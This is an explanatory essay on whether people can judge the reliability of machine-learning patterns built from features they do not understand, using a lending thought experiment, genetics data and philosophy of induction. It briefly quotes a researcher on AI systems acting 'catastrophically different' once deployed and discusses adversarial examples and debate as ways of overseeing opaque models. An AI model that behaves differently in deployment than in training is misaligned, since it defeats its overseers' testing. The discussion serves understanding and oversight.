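# Whether people can judge the reliability of patterns that machine learning finds in data they do not understand

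## The shoe-tying case and the argument it suggests

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it. Banks use such rules to estimate who will repay a loan, and courts to estimate who will offend again. Some of these rules make sense to anyone who reads them, but others rest on patterns that nobody expected and nobody can explain afterwards, even when the predictions keep coming out right. People disagree about whether anyone can judge how far to rely on a rule like that, and a thought experiment about a lender illustrates why this is hard to judge.

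Suppose a lender takes applications at a counter where a camera records how applicants tie their shoes. The lender's software estimates each applicant's chance of repaying, and it gives lower estimates to people who use a certain knot. So far, people with low estimates have failed to repay much more often than people with high ones. Nobody at the lender knows why the knot is related to repayment. The lender refuses a woman whose application would have been just good enough if she had used a different knot.

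In a harder version of the case, the software uses thousands of details about as remote from money as the knot, such as the minute at which the applicant walked in, how hard she pressed the pen, and how many commas she put on the form. Each detail alone predicts repayment barely better than chance, and the lender could remove any one of them without changing more than a handful of decisions, but together they predict well. If the woman asks why the lender refused her, nobody can point to a single detail, like the knot, that decided it. A complete answer would run to thousands of lines, each of which would look irrelevant.

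Lenders already work with data that resemble this. Kesari (2025), in the *Iowa Law Review*, notes that some unconventional lending data have an intuitive link to credit, since someone who pays rent and utility bills on time will probably pay other debts on time too. It is hard to think of any plausible link for other items, such as Kesari's example of the applicant's IP address (the number that identifies a device's connection to the internet). The harder version has a modest counterpart in *Why you won't pay your loan back*, which describes a project that tried to predict default (failure to repay) from 294 numerical details about each client. The team compared each detail with the outcome using a rank correlation, which measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together, and found no significant relationships. Such a check can miss details that matter only in combination, so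 it does not prove that the data were useless.

### What a model learns, and how a lender tests it

A model, in machine learning, is a rule that turns a description of a case into a prediction. The lender's cases are applicants, and the prediction is an estimate of how likely an applicant is to default. A feature is one measured detail of the case, such as the knot or the time of day. Domingos (2012) illustrates the usual notation with a spam filter, whose input is a list of ones and zeros, x = (x₁, …, x_d), in which each entry is 1 if a given dictionary word appears in the email and 0 if it does not. In the lender's list, x₁ is 1 for the suspect knot and 0 for any other, x₂ is the minute of arrival, and so on up to x_d, where d is the number of features. The outcome y is 1 if the applicant defaults and 0 if she repays.

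When d runs from hundreds to millions, the data are called high-dimensional. The term comes from geometry, because one can treat each feature as an axis and each applicant as a point. With two features, the lender could plot all its applicants on a sheet of paper and look for clusters, but it couldn't do this with five thousand.

One simple kind of model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

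score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_dx_d

The lender refuses anyone whose score exceeds a threshold. In the easy version, the weight on the knot is large enough to push a borderline applicant over the threshold. In the harder version, every weight is small and only the sum matters. Many models in use are more complicated, because the effect of one feature depends on the values of others, but the sum is enough to state the puzzle.

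To train the model, the lender gathers, say, 100,000 old loans whose outcomes it knows, and a program adjusts the weights until the scores fit those outcomes. A pattern is the relation between features and outcome that the trained model uses to predict. A model's good fit to the old loans is weak evidence that it will predict new ones well, because a model with enough features can fit accidents of those particular borrowers that no future borrower will share. Statisticians call this overfitting. For Domingos, the test of a learning program is whether it gives correct outputs for examples it has not seen.

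The lender sets aside 20,000 of the loans before training and tests the finished model on them afterwards. This held-out test protects against overfitting, provided that nobody goes back and tunes the model until it passes. Even then, a high accuracy score can be misleading. In the data of *Why you won't pay your loan back*, almost 97 per cent of the cases were clients who did not default, so a model that predicted repayment for everyone would have been almost 97 per cent accurate but useless. The shoe-tying model predicts well only if it separates defaulters from repayers much better than that.

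The loans that the lender set aside come from the same branches and years as the loans it trained on, but next year's applicants do not. The lender may open in another city or run into a recession, slip-on shoes may come into fashion, or applicants may hear about the knot and start tying a different one. Each of these is a distribution shift, a difference between the cases on which the lender trained and tested its model and the cases on which it later uses the model. A Carnegie Mellon University lecture on why data-mining projects fail lists changing relationships between features and outcome separately from overfitting. The two problems are distinct, since a model can pass every held-out test and still fail when those relationships change. The lender in the harder version also faces two other problems on the lecture's list, weak relationships between features and outcome and the intrinsic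 difficulty of learning relationships among many variables.

Lehr and Ohm, writing for lawyers, divide machine learning into "playing with the data", the work of building a model, and "the running model", which makes decisions about people. They complain that legal scholars have focused almost entirely on the running model. The division is useful here because a held-out test is part of building a model, while distribution shift causes problems once the model is running. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, made a similar distinction in 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. He said a system may do what its makers want on the training distribution and then do something "catastrophically different" in deployment.

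### Does it predict, will it last, and is it fair?

Two people who argue about whether the shoe-tying model "works" may be asking different questions, and evidence that answers one may not answer the others.

The lender can test whether the pattern predicts repayment by using past cases held out from training. But it only has repayment records for people it lent to, so the test can't show whether the people it refused would have repaid.

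A pattern is reliable if it keeps predicting well across the conditions in which the lender will use it, some of which may not have arisen yet. The knot could be an excellent predictor for three years in one city and a worthless one in the fourth year, or across the river, and the results from those three years might contain no sign of this.

Even if the knot kept predicting default indefinitely, it might not be a proper ground for refusing someone a loan. The applicant could object that she had no way of knowing it counted, or that people tie their shoes that way because of arthritis, which a lender should not hold against them. Some laws require lenders to give reasons for a refusal, and a long record of accurate predictions may not be the kind of reason they require.

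*A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords* (2017) presents a legal thought experiment about an imaginary police tool, the Contraband Detector, that picks out homes likely to contain illegal weapons. The tool is around 80 per cent accurate, and data scientists expect that to rise. It uses more than 100 input variables, and officers do not know which of them decided a given case. When the officers request a search warrant and the judge asks what probable cause they have, they can point only to the tool. The judge can fully accept the 80 per cent figure and still not know whether to sign the warrant.

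A pattern can also stop being predictive while remaining a fair thing to consider. Most people would accept that a lender may fairly consider a history of unpaid utility bills, but that history would lose its predictive value if the government started to pay everyone's bills.

### Secret, too complex, or senseless

People who distrust models like the lender's tend to call them black boxes, a term that covers more than one complaint. MIT Technology Review's *New research aims to solve the problem of AI bias* (2017) distinguishes systems that are too complicated to understand easily from proprietary ones that companies refuse to explain. It describes how Sarah Tan and colleagues tried out a method for looking inside black boxes, using two risk models: one for loans from the peer-to-peer lending company LendingClub and one from Northpointe, a company that serves courts.

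Secrecy is the simpler complaint, at least in principle, because a regulator can order the lender to publish its rule, and the public then knows what the lender knows. But if the model is too complex, the lender could publish every weight and every interaction between features, and still no reader could hold enough of it in mind to say how the model arrived at one refusal. Philosophers of science call this epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the parts of it that bear on whether to believe the result.

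The first version of the shoe-tying case fits neither complaint. The lender can state the rule about the knot, and a child could apply it, but nobody has any idea why it should hold. The same is true of Kesari's IP address, since "a customer at this address is a worse risk" is a clear sentence. World Economic Forum's *When AI tries to make sense of nonsense* (2021) describes a similar problem that can occur with images, called "overinterpretation", in which a model makes confident predictions from details that make no sense to human beings. A person could see those details and be no better able to judge whether to trust the prediction.

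One way to separate the complaints is to imagine giving the applicant a full statement of the rule in words she can follow. This would resolve the complaints about secrecy and complexity, although nobody may be able to write such a statement for a complex rule. It would not resolve the complaint that the rule makes no sense. The harder version of the case combines complexity with senselessness, so a tool that reduced the thousands of features to the ten with the largest weights would give her a shorter list of things that seem to have nothing to do with debt.

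### The argument

The worry that the case raises can be set out as follows.

1. Models can predict well from thousands of weak features, that is, features which taken alone predict the outcome barely better than chance.
2. Whether such a pattern lasts depends on why it holds.
3. People without an intuitive grasp of the data cannot tell why it holds.
4. No other method fully makes up for this.

Therefore people cannot judge the reliability of such a pattern.

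Premise 1 is partly a mathematical claim and partly an empirical one. If it were false, the harder version would be unrealistic, and lenders could use only a few features that a person can think about one by one.

Three possible explanations for the knot pattern illustrate premise 2. Careless people may favour the knot and also forget their payments, in which case the pattern could well survive a move to another city. Or a large employer near the first branch may have issued boots that its staff tied that way, and may have been laying people off, in which case the pattern would end with the layoffs. Or the camera at a branch in a poorer district may blur the picture, so that the software records the suspect knot for nearly everyone there. The pattern would then have nothing to do with shoes, and a new camera would destroy it. If the old loans and the held-out loans come from the same branches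 and years, all three explanations fit the test results equally well, and they lead to different predictions only when something changes.

"Intuitive grasp" in premise 3 means enough background knowledge of what tends to go with what to rank such stories before seeing the results of a change. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, gave Filan (2021) an example in which people have it. A model that learns to label dog breeds from pictures in which every husky stands on snow may fail on a husky on grass. Barnes imagines people who know nothing about breeds but know vaguely what a dog is. They would find a description of a husky based on grey fur and pointed ears more plausible than one based on snow in the picture, and they would be right. According to premise 3, people faced with knots, commas and pen pressure have no comparable background knowledge.

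Barnes also describes knowledge supported only by the fact that a heuristic was reasonable to begin with and worked on all the training data. The grounds for a prediction are the features it uses and the reason those features go with the outcome. In the shoe-tying case, the lender has the features but not the reason, so it relies on the model's track record of measured successes and failures. Geoffrey Irving, another OpenAI researcher at the time, was generally more hopeful that reasons could be explained. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), he said that he did not expect "magic in decision making" and that if a very smart person had a better way to decide something, there ought to be some way to explain it to him. But he also gave the example of someone who has looked at all the past weather and simply feels that it will rain tomorrow.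 He admitted that his own proposal, in which AI systems debate before a human judge, did not yet have a good way to include that sort of statistical intuition.

The argument depends most on premise 4, because people have several ways of relying on things they do not understand. They can ask for an explanation of the model in other terms, get help from another AI system, or watch how the model performs and trust it accordingly. Because premise 4 includes the word "fully", it would still be true if a method worked nine times in ten, but the conclusion would then have to be limited to the remaining tenth. The conclusion also needs a definite meaning before anyone can test it. One reasonable reading is that a person who examines the pattern is no better at predicting whether it will last than a person who has seen only the held-out score.

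If the conclusion is true, the lender faces an awkward choice. Christiano described the same choice with an example in which an AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it turns out well, or refuse it because they do not understand it. A policy of refusing such proposals would rule out many things the system could do for them. In lending, Stanford Graduate School of Business reports research in which the more complex black-box credit models predicted default more accurately and were also more equal across demographic groups. A lender that gave up every pattern it could not understand might therefore refuse more people who would have repaid.

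## How thousands of nearly irrelevant features make a strong prediction

The argument's first premise is that models can predict well from thousands of weak features. We can check the arithmetic behind this premise with made-up numbers. The best evidence on whether real data resemble those numbers comes from genetics.

### Ten thousand weak features

Suppose half of the lender's applicants will default and half will repay. For convenience, let y be +1 for a defaulter and −1 for a repayer, instead of the 1 and 0 used earlier. The lender measures 10,000 features of each applicant. Every feature averages +0.02 among defaulters and −0.02 among repayers, and within each group its values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The features are also independent within each group, so if the lender already knows which group an applicant is in, knowing her pen pressure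 doesn't help predict her use of commas.

The average difference between defaulters and repayers is tiny. If the feature were height, with a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, the two groups' averages would differ by less than 3 millimetres.

With one feature, the lender's best rule is to predict default whenever the value is above zero. Let Φ(z) be the normal cumulative distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its middle. A defaulter's value is above zero with probability Φ(0.02), or 50.8 per cent, and by symmetry a repayer's value is below zero with the same probability. Over a thousand applicants, the lender would make about eight more correct guesses than someone tossing a coin.

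Now let the lender add up all 10,000 values. The averages add, so a defaulter's total averages 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 and a repayer's averages −200. The scatter grows more slowly, because high values on some features cancel low values on others. For independent features the variances add, and the standard deviation of the total is √10,000 = 100. Zero therefore lies two standard deviations from the middle of each group, and the lender is right with probability Φ(2), or 97.7 per cent. For d features the same steps give

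accuracy = Φ(0.02 × √d)

| Number of features | Accuracy of the summed score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% |
| 100 | 57.9% |
| 1,000 | 73.6% |
| 2,500 | 84.1% |
| 10,000 | 97.7% |
| 40,000 | 99.997% |

Of the 10,000 features, a typical defaulter has about 5,080 that point towards default and 4,920 that point towards repayment. Dropping any one feature makes the lender wrong in about one more decision in 185,000, and if half of them are dropped at random, the lender is still right 92 per cent of the time.

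### What the lender would see in the weights

So far the lender has known that every feature deserves the same weight. In practice it has to estimate the weights from old loans, say 1,000 of them. A simple method is to multiply each borrower's value on a feature by her label, +1 or −1, and average the products over all borrowers. The estimated weight averages 0.02 across samples, which is the correct value, but its standard deviation is 1/√1,000, or about 0.032, so the typical error is larger than the weight itself.

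A weight has the wrong sign when the error moves it past zero, which takes an error of at least 0.02/0.032 = 0.63 standard deviations in the wrong direction. The probability of that is Φ(−0.63), or about 26 per cent, so roughly 2,600 of the 10,000 weights would turn evidence of default into evidence of repayment, or the reverse.

The score still works quite well on new applicants. When the lender adds up the weights, their errors mostly cancel and the total stays near 200, so a new defaulter's score averages 0.02 × 200 = 4. The standard deviation of her score is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Each squared weight averages 0.02² + 1/1,000 = 0.0014, so they add up to 14, and the standard deviation is √14 = 3.74. The accuracy is Φ(4/3.74), or about 86 per cent. Weights with the wrong sign do less damage than one would expect from their number because they are on average little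 more than half the size of the others.

A person who went through the list of weights would find almost none they could rely on. At the usual 5 per cent level of statistical significance, about 970 features would pass, but about 500 would pass even if all 10,000 were useless. Domingos gives the example of 1,000 mutual funds that each have an even chance of beating the market in any year. One of them will quite likely beat it ten years running by luck. If the lender made the test strict enough to allow for 10,000 attempts, the expected number of features that pass would be 0.4, so most probably none would. Keeping only the 100 features with the largest weights would not help much, since a score built from those alone would be right about 58 per cent of the time.

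With 80,000 old loans, as in the lender's original training set, nearly every weight would have the right sign, most features would pass even the strict test, and accuracy would rise to 97.6 per cent. The lender would then know that pen pressure is related to default, but would still not know why.

In the made-up data every feature is slightly useful, whereas real lists also contain useless ones. *Feature selection by Higher Criticism thresholding* (2008) describes the usual situation in genomics, where researchers measure everything because they cannot tell in advance what will matter, and the useful features are probably both rare and weak. *Optimal classification in sparse Gaussian graphic model* (Fan, Jin and Yao, 2013) studies a two-group model much like the lender's, but with mostly useless features and far fewer examples than features. It finds that when the useful features are weak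 but not too rare, a model can sort new cases correctly even though nobody could identify the useful features. In part of the range where useful features are rarer, the best classifier has to include so many useless features that they make up nearly everything it selects, according to *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (2014). Someone who checked that classifier's features one by one would correctly conclude that almost all of them were irrelevant, but would be wrong to infer that the classifier did not work.

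However, if the useful features are too rare and too weak for the amount of data, no method does better than guessing. Statisticians have worked out where this limit lies for two groups, and *Multiclass Classification with Rare Useful Features* (2026) extends the work to more than two. The mathematics therefore supports premise 1 as a claim about what can happen, but it doesn't imply that every large set of features will predict something.

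### Small changes that ruin the sum

The 97.7 per cent holds only if conditions stay the same to within a few hundredths of a standard deviation. Suppose the lender goes back to equal weights and buys a new measuring device that adds 0.04 to every feature. A defaulter's total now averages 600, and the lender catches almost all defaulters. But a repayer's average total rises from −200 to +200, so the lender refuses 97.7 per cent of the people who would have repaid. Overall accuracy falls to about 51 per cent. The lender could not have foreseen this from the old held-out test, and checking the features one at a time would hardly help, because the average of a single feature over 1,000 new applicants is uncertain by about 0.03.

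The lender would notice this change, because it would suddenly be refusing nearly everyone. Once it found the cause, it could restore its accuracy to 97.7 per cent by raising the threshold from 0 to 400. A worse change would add 0.04 to every feature for repayers and subtract 0.04 for defaulters. Accuracy would then drop to 2.3 per cent, but the lender would still refuse half its applicants.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analysed that worse change in a similar model, to study adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. In the paper's model, each of d weak features has an average value of η times the label, and one strong feature agrees with the label 95 per cent of the time. Averaging the weak features gives more than 99 per cent accuracy once η reaches 3/√d. (The lender's 0.02 is 2/√d.)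 An adversary who can move each weak feature by 2η towards the wrong group cuts this to below 1 per cent. A classifier that used only the strong feature would stay 95 per cent accurate under such small changes.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this model, any classifier with at least 99 per cent accuracy on ordinary cases has at most 19 per cent against the adversary. More data would not help, because the conflict between the two kinds of accuracy comes from how the features relate to the label. They also found that an ordinary linear classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, gave weight even to features weakly related to the label. As they let the classifier use more of these features, its accuracy rose and its resistance to small changes fell.

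An adversary can push thousands of features in the most harmful direction at once, which accidents rarely do. If 10,000 separate accidents each moved one feature up or down by 0.04 at random, the typical effect on the total would be 0.04 × √10,000 = 4, which is negligible next to 200. Losing any one feature would also make little difference to the total. But a change that affects many features together, such as a new camera at the lender's counter or a different scanner in a hospital, could shift it substantially.

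Shared causes can also weaken the score from the beginning. An applicant in a hurry may tie her shoes, press the pen and punctuate differently, so the random variations in her features no longer cancel out. Suppose every pair of features has a correlation of just 0.01 within each group. The variance of the total is then 10,000 from the separate features plus about 1,000,000 from the roughly 50 million pairs. The standard deviation rises from 100 to about 1,005, and accuracy is Φ(200/1,005), or about 58 per cent. The 10,000 features now predict only as well as about 99 independent ones, and a million of them would do hardly any better. The lender could avoid this if half the features were higher for defaulters and half were lower, because subtracting one half from the other would remove most of the shared noise. Unlike the effect of the new device, noise that was present in the old loans shows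 up in the held-out test, so the lender would learn that its score was poor before using it.

The reliability of such a score depends heavily on whether the features fail separately or together, and the weights contain no information about that.

### Features that matter only together

A feature can also be useless alone and still be indispensable. Suppose half the applicants come in the morning and half in the afternoon, and half of each group write in blue ink and half in black. Morning applicants who use blue ink and afternoon applicants who use black ink all repay, and everyone else defaults. The default rate is then 50 per cent among morning applicants, afternoon applicants, users of blue ink and users of black ink. The lender can predict every outcome from the two features together, but can do no better than chance with only one of them.

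Logicians call this relation exclusive-or, because an applicant defaults if she came in the morning or wrote in blue ink, but not if she did both. If each feature is coded as +1 when true and −1 when false, the product of the two is −1 for applicants who default and +1 for the rest. No weighted sum of the two features can sort all four groups correctly, but a model that lets one feature change the effect of the other can. Domingos notes that the relation extends to any number of features and gets harder to see as the number grows. With ten features, someone who knew nine of them would still have to guess. The loan project checked its 294 details one at a time, so it would have missed any such pattern.

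Finding such combinations is hard. Ten thousand features form almost 50 million pairs, and at the 5 per cent level about 2.5 million of those would look significant by chance alone. Domingos warns that searching very many features for useful combinations may take too long or lead to overfitting. Exclusive-or is an extreme case, and the successful scores in genetics mostly just add up the effects of single features. But where a model does rely on combinations, a person won't find them by checking features one at a time.

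### Predicting body weight from a million variants

The real method most similar to the 10,000-feature model is the polygenic score, which predicts a trait or a disease from a person's DNA. People's DNA differs at millions of single positions, called variants. In a genome-wide association study, researchers record the variants of many people and estimate a weight for each variant, which is how much the trait rises or falls with each copy. The score multiplies the number of copies of each variant a person carries (0, 1 or 2) by that variant's weight and adds up the results. The lender's model computes the same kind of sum.

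*Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face* describes a 2010 study of more than 180,000 people that found 180 variants significantly associated with height. Together they explained about 10 per cent of the variation in height, although twin studies suggest that around 80 per cent is inherited. *Estimating the Number of Polygenic Diseases Among Six Mutually Exclusive Entities* describes a later study of 5.4 million people that raised the number of variants to 12,111.

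In a study of body mass index (weight relative to height) in 339,224 people, 97 genetic variants passed the strict test. They account for about 2.7 per cent of the variation in the index, according to *Trans‐ethnic polygenic risk scores for body mass index*. *Polygenic prediction of body mass index and obesity through the life course* (2025) reports that a widely used score based on a study of the same size explains about 8.5 per cent. Different ways of building a score may account for some of the gap, but much of the predictive power seems to have come from variants that nobody could have singled out with confidence.

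The 2025 study used data from up to 5.1 million people and up to 1.3 million variants. Its score explains 17.6 per cent of the variation among people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British research database. The lender's made-up score would explain far more, 80 per cent of the variation in its outcome. Even so, 69.5 per cent of the people in the top hundredth of the study's score were obese, against 1.7 per cent in the bottom hundredth. The score also adds to what a doctor could learn in other ways. For children aged eight, facts available at birth, such as birthweight and the mother's weight, explained 11 per cent of the variation, and adding the score raised this to 21 per cent.

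The same score explains 5.1 to 6.3 per cent of the variation among African Americans and 2.2 per cent in rural Uganda, even though researchers built it using data from people of several ancestries. Scores made from European data alone also lose much of their accuracy in people of other ancestries. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* (Alemu, Young and colleagues, 2025) tested such scores, each with about 2.9 million variants, on dozens of traits. On average the scores kept 28 per cent of their European accuracy among people of African ancestry in the UK Biobank, 31 per cent among East Asians and 54 per cent among South Asians. Scores for cognition and education kept 12 per cent among people of African ancestry.

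One reason is that many variants in a score have no effect themselves. They predict because people tend to inherit them together with a nearby variant that does have an effect, and how strongly the two are correlated differs between populations. Alemu and colleagues attribute 82 per cent of the loss in African ancestry to differences in this correlation and in how common the variants are. The shares for East and South Asian ancestry are 34 and 25 per cent.

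Another reason may be that some weights reflect family circumstances, or who has children with whom, more than biology. Researchers can reduce this problem by estimating weights from differences within families, where chance decides which relative inherits what. For body mass index, the score built this way kept 34 per cent of the accuracy it had in Europeans when applied to people of African ancestry, while the standard score kept 5 per cent. The within-family studies were smaller, so their scores were generally less accurate to begin with.

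Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) also found something like the wrong-sign weights in *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*. They built scores from 336,923 people, then re-estimated the weights in other people who were genetically fairly close to the first group. For the number of lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, 31.7 per cent of the variants changed sign. Chance alone can change signs. In the lender's model, it would make two samples of 1,000 loans disagree about the sign of 39 per cent of the features. But for triglycerides, a type of blood fat whose level is about as heritable as lymphocyte count, only 9.6 per cent of the variants changed sign. Wang and colleagues suspect that the effects of variants involved in immunity change quickly during evolution.

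They also found it hard to predict for whom a score would fail. Genetic distance from the original group explained only about half a per cent of the variation in individual errors for height, and for most traits a measure of neighbourhood deprivation explained slightly more than genetic distance did. For some white-blood-cell traits, accuracy fell almost to zero at a short genetic distance, whereas for body weight it was highest at an intermediate distance. Several of the results surprised them, even though they are specialists with hundreds of thousands of cases and a well-developed theory of inheritance.

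### Website visits and Facebook likes

A famous example from lending is closer to the easy version of the shoe-tying case, though people sometimes mention it together with the harder one. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) tried to predict default from the digital footprint, the information people leave by visiting a website or registering on it. Using more than 250,000 observations, they found that these simple, easily accessible variables matched the information in a credit bureau score, which summarises a person's borrowing history. Their working paper had made the stronger claim that the variables "equal or exceed" it. The footprint added information that the bureau score lacked, and it worked about as well for customers who had no bureau score.

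This is good evidence that odd details can predict repayment, but it is not evidence about thousands of weak features, because a person can consider a short list of simple variables one at a time and guess what each might stand for, though the guesses might be wrong. An applicant who found out which variables counted might also be able to change some of them.

Facebook likes predict some personal characteristics better than others. In 2013 Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel tested such predictions using the likes of more than 58,000 users. *Toward Psychoinformatics* reports that the predictions of sexuality, ethnicity and political attitudes were right in more than 80 per cent of cases. Personality was harder to predict, with correlations between .29 and .43 for the five traits that psychologists usually measure. Even a correlation of .40 means that the prediction and the personality test share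 only 16 per cent of their variation.

*Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes a table of about 55,000 likes, with a 1 wherever a user had liked an item. The researchers compressed it to 100 components, each a weighted mixture of likes that tend to occur together, and made their predictions from those. But a single like may be informative and easy to understand, as when people who like a politician's page vote for that politician's party. We therefore cannot tell from the overall accuracy how much of the prediction came from obvious likes and how much from many obscure ones.

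Later research has found personality about as predictable as the original study did. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* reports a meta-analysis that pooled studies of various traces on social media and found correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Another meta-analysis found an average of about 0.3. Neither exactly repeated the 2013 study, but they make it unlikely that its personality results were a fluke of one dataset. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) applied the approach to income. Likes and status updates predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans with a correlation of up to 0.43, and they improved predictions that already used basic facts about each person's social background.

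Of these cases, only polygenic scores clearly rest on many features that are each weak and meaningless to a layperson. They predict much less well than the lender's hypothetical score. Geneticists also have an advantage over the lender, because they know that a person's later weight cannot have caused her inherited variants, which are fixed at conception. The lender cannot rule out that kind of reverse causation, since an applicant may press harder with the pen because she is already behind on her debts.

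## What makes a pattern reliable and not only accurate

According to premise 2 of the argument, whether a pattern lasts depends on why it holds. A past record, however long, always fits more than one rule, and those rules can make different predictions. So even if the suspect knot has gone with default across 100,000 old loans, that record alone is not enough to show that the same will hold for the next loan, though a practical lender might see no need for an explanation involving careless people or company boots.

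### One record, rival rules

In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point with an invented word. Something is "grue" if it is green before a future time t, or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is green and, since t has not yet come, also grue. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules imply different colors for emeralds after t. Goodman called a property projectible if we may extend it from past cases to new ones, and he asked what makes green projectible and grue not.

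The lender could define an applicant as "flagged" if she applies before 1 January next year and ties the suspect knot, or applies on or after that date and ties any other knot. The rule "flagged applicants tend to default" fits the old loans exactly as well as the rule "applicants who tie the suspect knot tend to default". From 1 January, the two rules lead to opposite decisions. They get the same score on a held-out test because the held-out loans also come from before that date.

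A natural objection is that "flagged" and "grue" have a date in their definitions. Goodman answered that this depends on which words we start with, as *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) explains. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before t, green afterwards) would have to define green as "grue before t and bleen afterwards", so to them green would be the property with a date in it. Goodman concluded that green has the advantage only because people have used it to make predictions for so long. In 1969, the American philosopher W. V. Quine offered a more reassuring answer. He argued that evolution shaped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors survive, so the properties that strike us as natural are a fairly good, though fallible, guide to the future.

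Neither answer helps the lender much. People have no long history of using knots and commas to predict debt, and noticing pen pressure did not help our ancestors survive. But neither answer shows that such features are unfit for prediction. Buckner points out that Quine regarded our inborn sense of similarity as a starting point that mature sciences leave behind.

Sometimes the correct rule has a hidden expiry date, as grue does. Grue itself seems like a mere puzzle because we don't expect anything to happen to emeralds at time t. But if the large employer's boots and layoffs explain the knot pattern, the correct rule is "people with this knot tend to default until the layoffs end". The lender would have no reason to consider that rule without knowing about the employer.

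In the 1960s, the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a related result called the ugly duckling theorem. If we count all the properties that two things share and give every property the same weight, every pair of things is equally similar, so an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another.

For example, suppose that of three applicants, Anna and Beth tie the suspect knot and Clare ties a different one, while Anna and Clare write in blue ink and Beth writes in black. By combining these details with "and", "or" and "not", we can pick out any group among the three women. This gives eight properties, including one that all of them have and one that none has. Each pair shares two of the eight. One is the property that everyone has. The other is the suspect knot for Anna and Beth, blue ink for Anna and Clare, and "ties a different knot or writes in black ink" for Beth and Clare.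 In general, with n distinguishable cases there are 2ⁿ properties, and any two cases share 2ⁿ⁻² of them.

Most people would deny that "ties a different knot or writes in black ink" is a proper property, which means giving simple properties more weight than complicated ones. Which properties look simple depends on the details we start from, as with green and grue. A program that learns from examples must therefore favour some patterns over others before it sees any data. The lender's weighted sum favours patterns in which each feature contributes separately. We can check against the old loans that this preference has worked so far, but not that it will suit next year's applicants.

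### What people mean by "spurious"

People often dismiss patterns like the knot as spurious correlations. In statistics, the phrase means correlations that are not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, use the moon to show how they arise. In a small sample, the moon's phase may happen to correlate with air quality, but this chance correlation disappears with more data. The correlation between the range of the tides and the brightness of the night persists, because the moon's phase affects both. Statisticians call a correlation with such a common cause confounded.

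The lender's held-out test protects well against chance correlations but not at all against confounded ones. A confounded correlation may still last, however. The moon will keep affecting both the tides and the light, so brightness at night is a stable sign of the tides even though it doesn't cause them. Bell and Wang note that a model could predict tides from it fairly well. The knot may also be a stable sign if carelessness explains the knot pattern, but if the boots and the layoffs explain it, the pattern is just as confounded and will soon end.

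A shortcut is a pattern that predicts well in the data at hand but fails in other cases where the intended task can still be solved. Robert Geirhos and colleagues drew attention to the idea in 2020. In a well-known example, a model has to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so the model can do well by relying mainly on background colour, but it then fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach. We attribute the failure to the model rather than the task because the cow is still easy to recognise.

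The lender's blurry camera produces a shortcut of this kind, because the lender could still judge applicants by their incomes after changing cameras. Other failures in lending are harder to classify, because nobody can see whether an applicant will default the way anyone can see the cow in a photograph. When a credit model stops working, it may have relied on a shortcut, or repayment itself may have become harder to predict.

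Bell and Wang examined 65 papers on spurious correlations, 49 from a random sample and 16 chosen because they were often cited, and found that researchers call a correlation spurious for four different reasons. Some object that it has nothing to do with the task, some that it will not hold in new data, some that a person would not use it, and some that using it would do harm.

The knot fails at least two of these standards. It seems to have nothing to do with debt, and no loan officer would think of using it. It may also be harmful, if people with arthritis tie their shoes that way. But it could fail all three and still predict default for decades. Only the standard about new data concerns reliability, so proving that a pattern is spurious in one of the other senses does not show that it will stop working.

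### Reliable patterns need not be causal

Bell and Wang describe a popular view of causation in which one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. The tides do not cause the brightness of the night by that test, because a barrier across a bay would change the tides but not the light. A pattern can therefore be reliable without being causal. Many of the DNA variants in polygenic scores also predict a trait without causing it, and they predict it well as long as the score is used within the population that supplied the data.

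A pattern can be unreliable even when it reflects a real cause, because a cause produces its effect only under certain conditions, and those conditions can change. Suppose most of a lender's borrowers heat their homes with oil, and a sharp rise in the oil price causes some of them to default. Once those borrowers have replaced their oil boilers, the same rise will no longer cause defaults, and a model that relies on the oil price will fail.

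Causal knowledge is still useful, because the lender can use it to work out which changes to worry about. If applicants hear about the knot and start tying a different one, careless people will still be careless, but the knot will no longer identify them. A pattern based on a cause of default would be more reliable when applicants try to look good, since they would have to change the cause itself and would then be less likely to default. But reliability ultimately depends on whether the link between the feature and the outcome, causal or not, will survive the changes that are going to happen.

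### Learning from wrongly labelled pictures

So far we have assumed that people can name the features, even when they can't explain them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) claimed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image models rely partly on features people cannot perceive. They studied adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that make a model fail. Many researchers had attributed these failures to flaws in the models, such as overfitting.

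Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" more broadly than this account has, to mean any number calculated from an image, such as a measure of how furry it looks. If each image x has a label y of +1 or −1, a feature f is useful when the average of y × f(x) is above zero, meaning that the feature tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to each image. By these definitions, the lender's 10,000 weak features are useful but not robust.

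The main experiment went as follows.

1. The team trained a neural network, a model that passes its input through many layers of weighted sums, on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.
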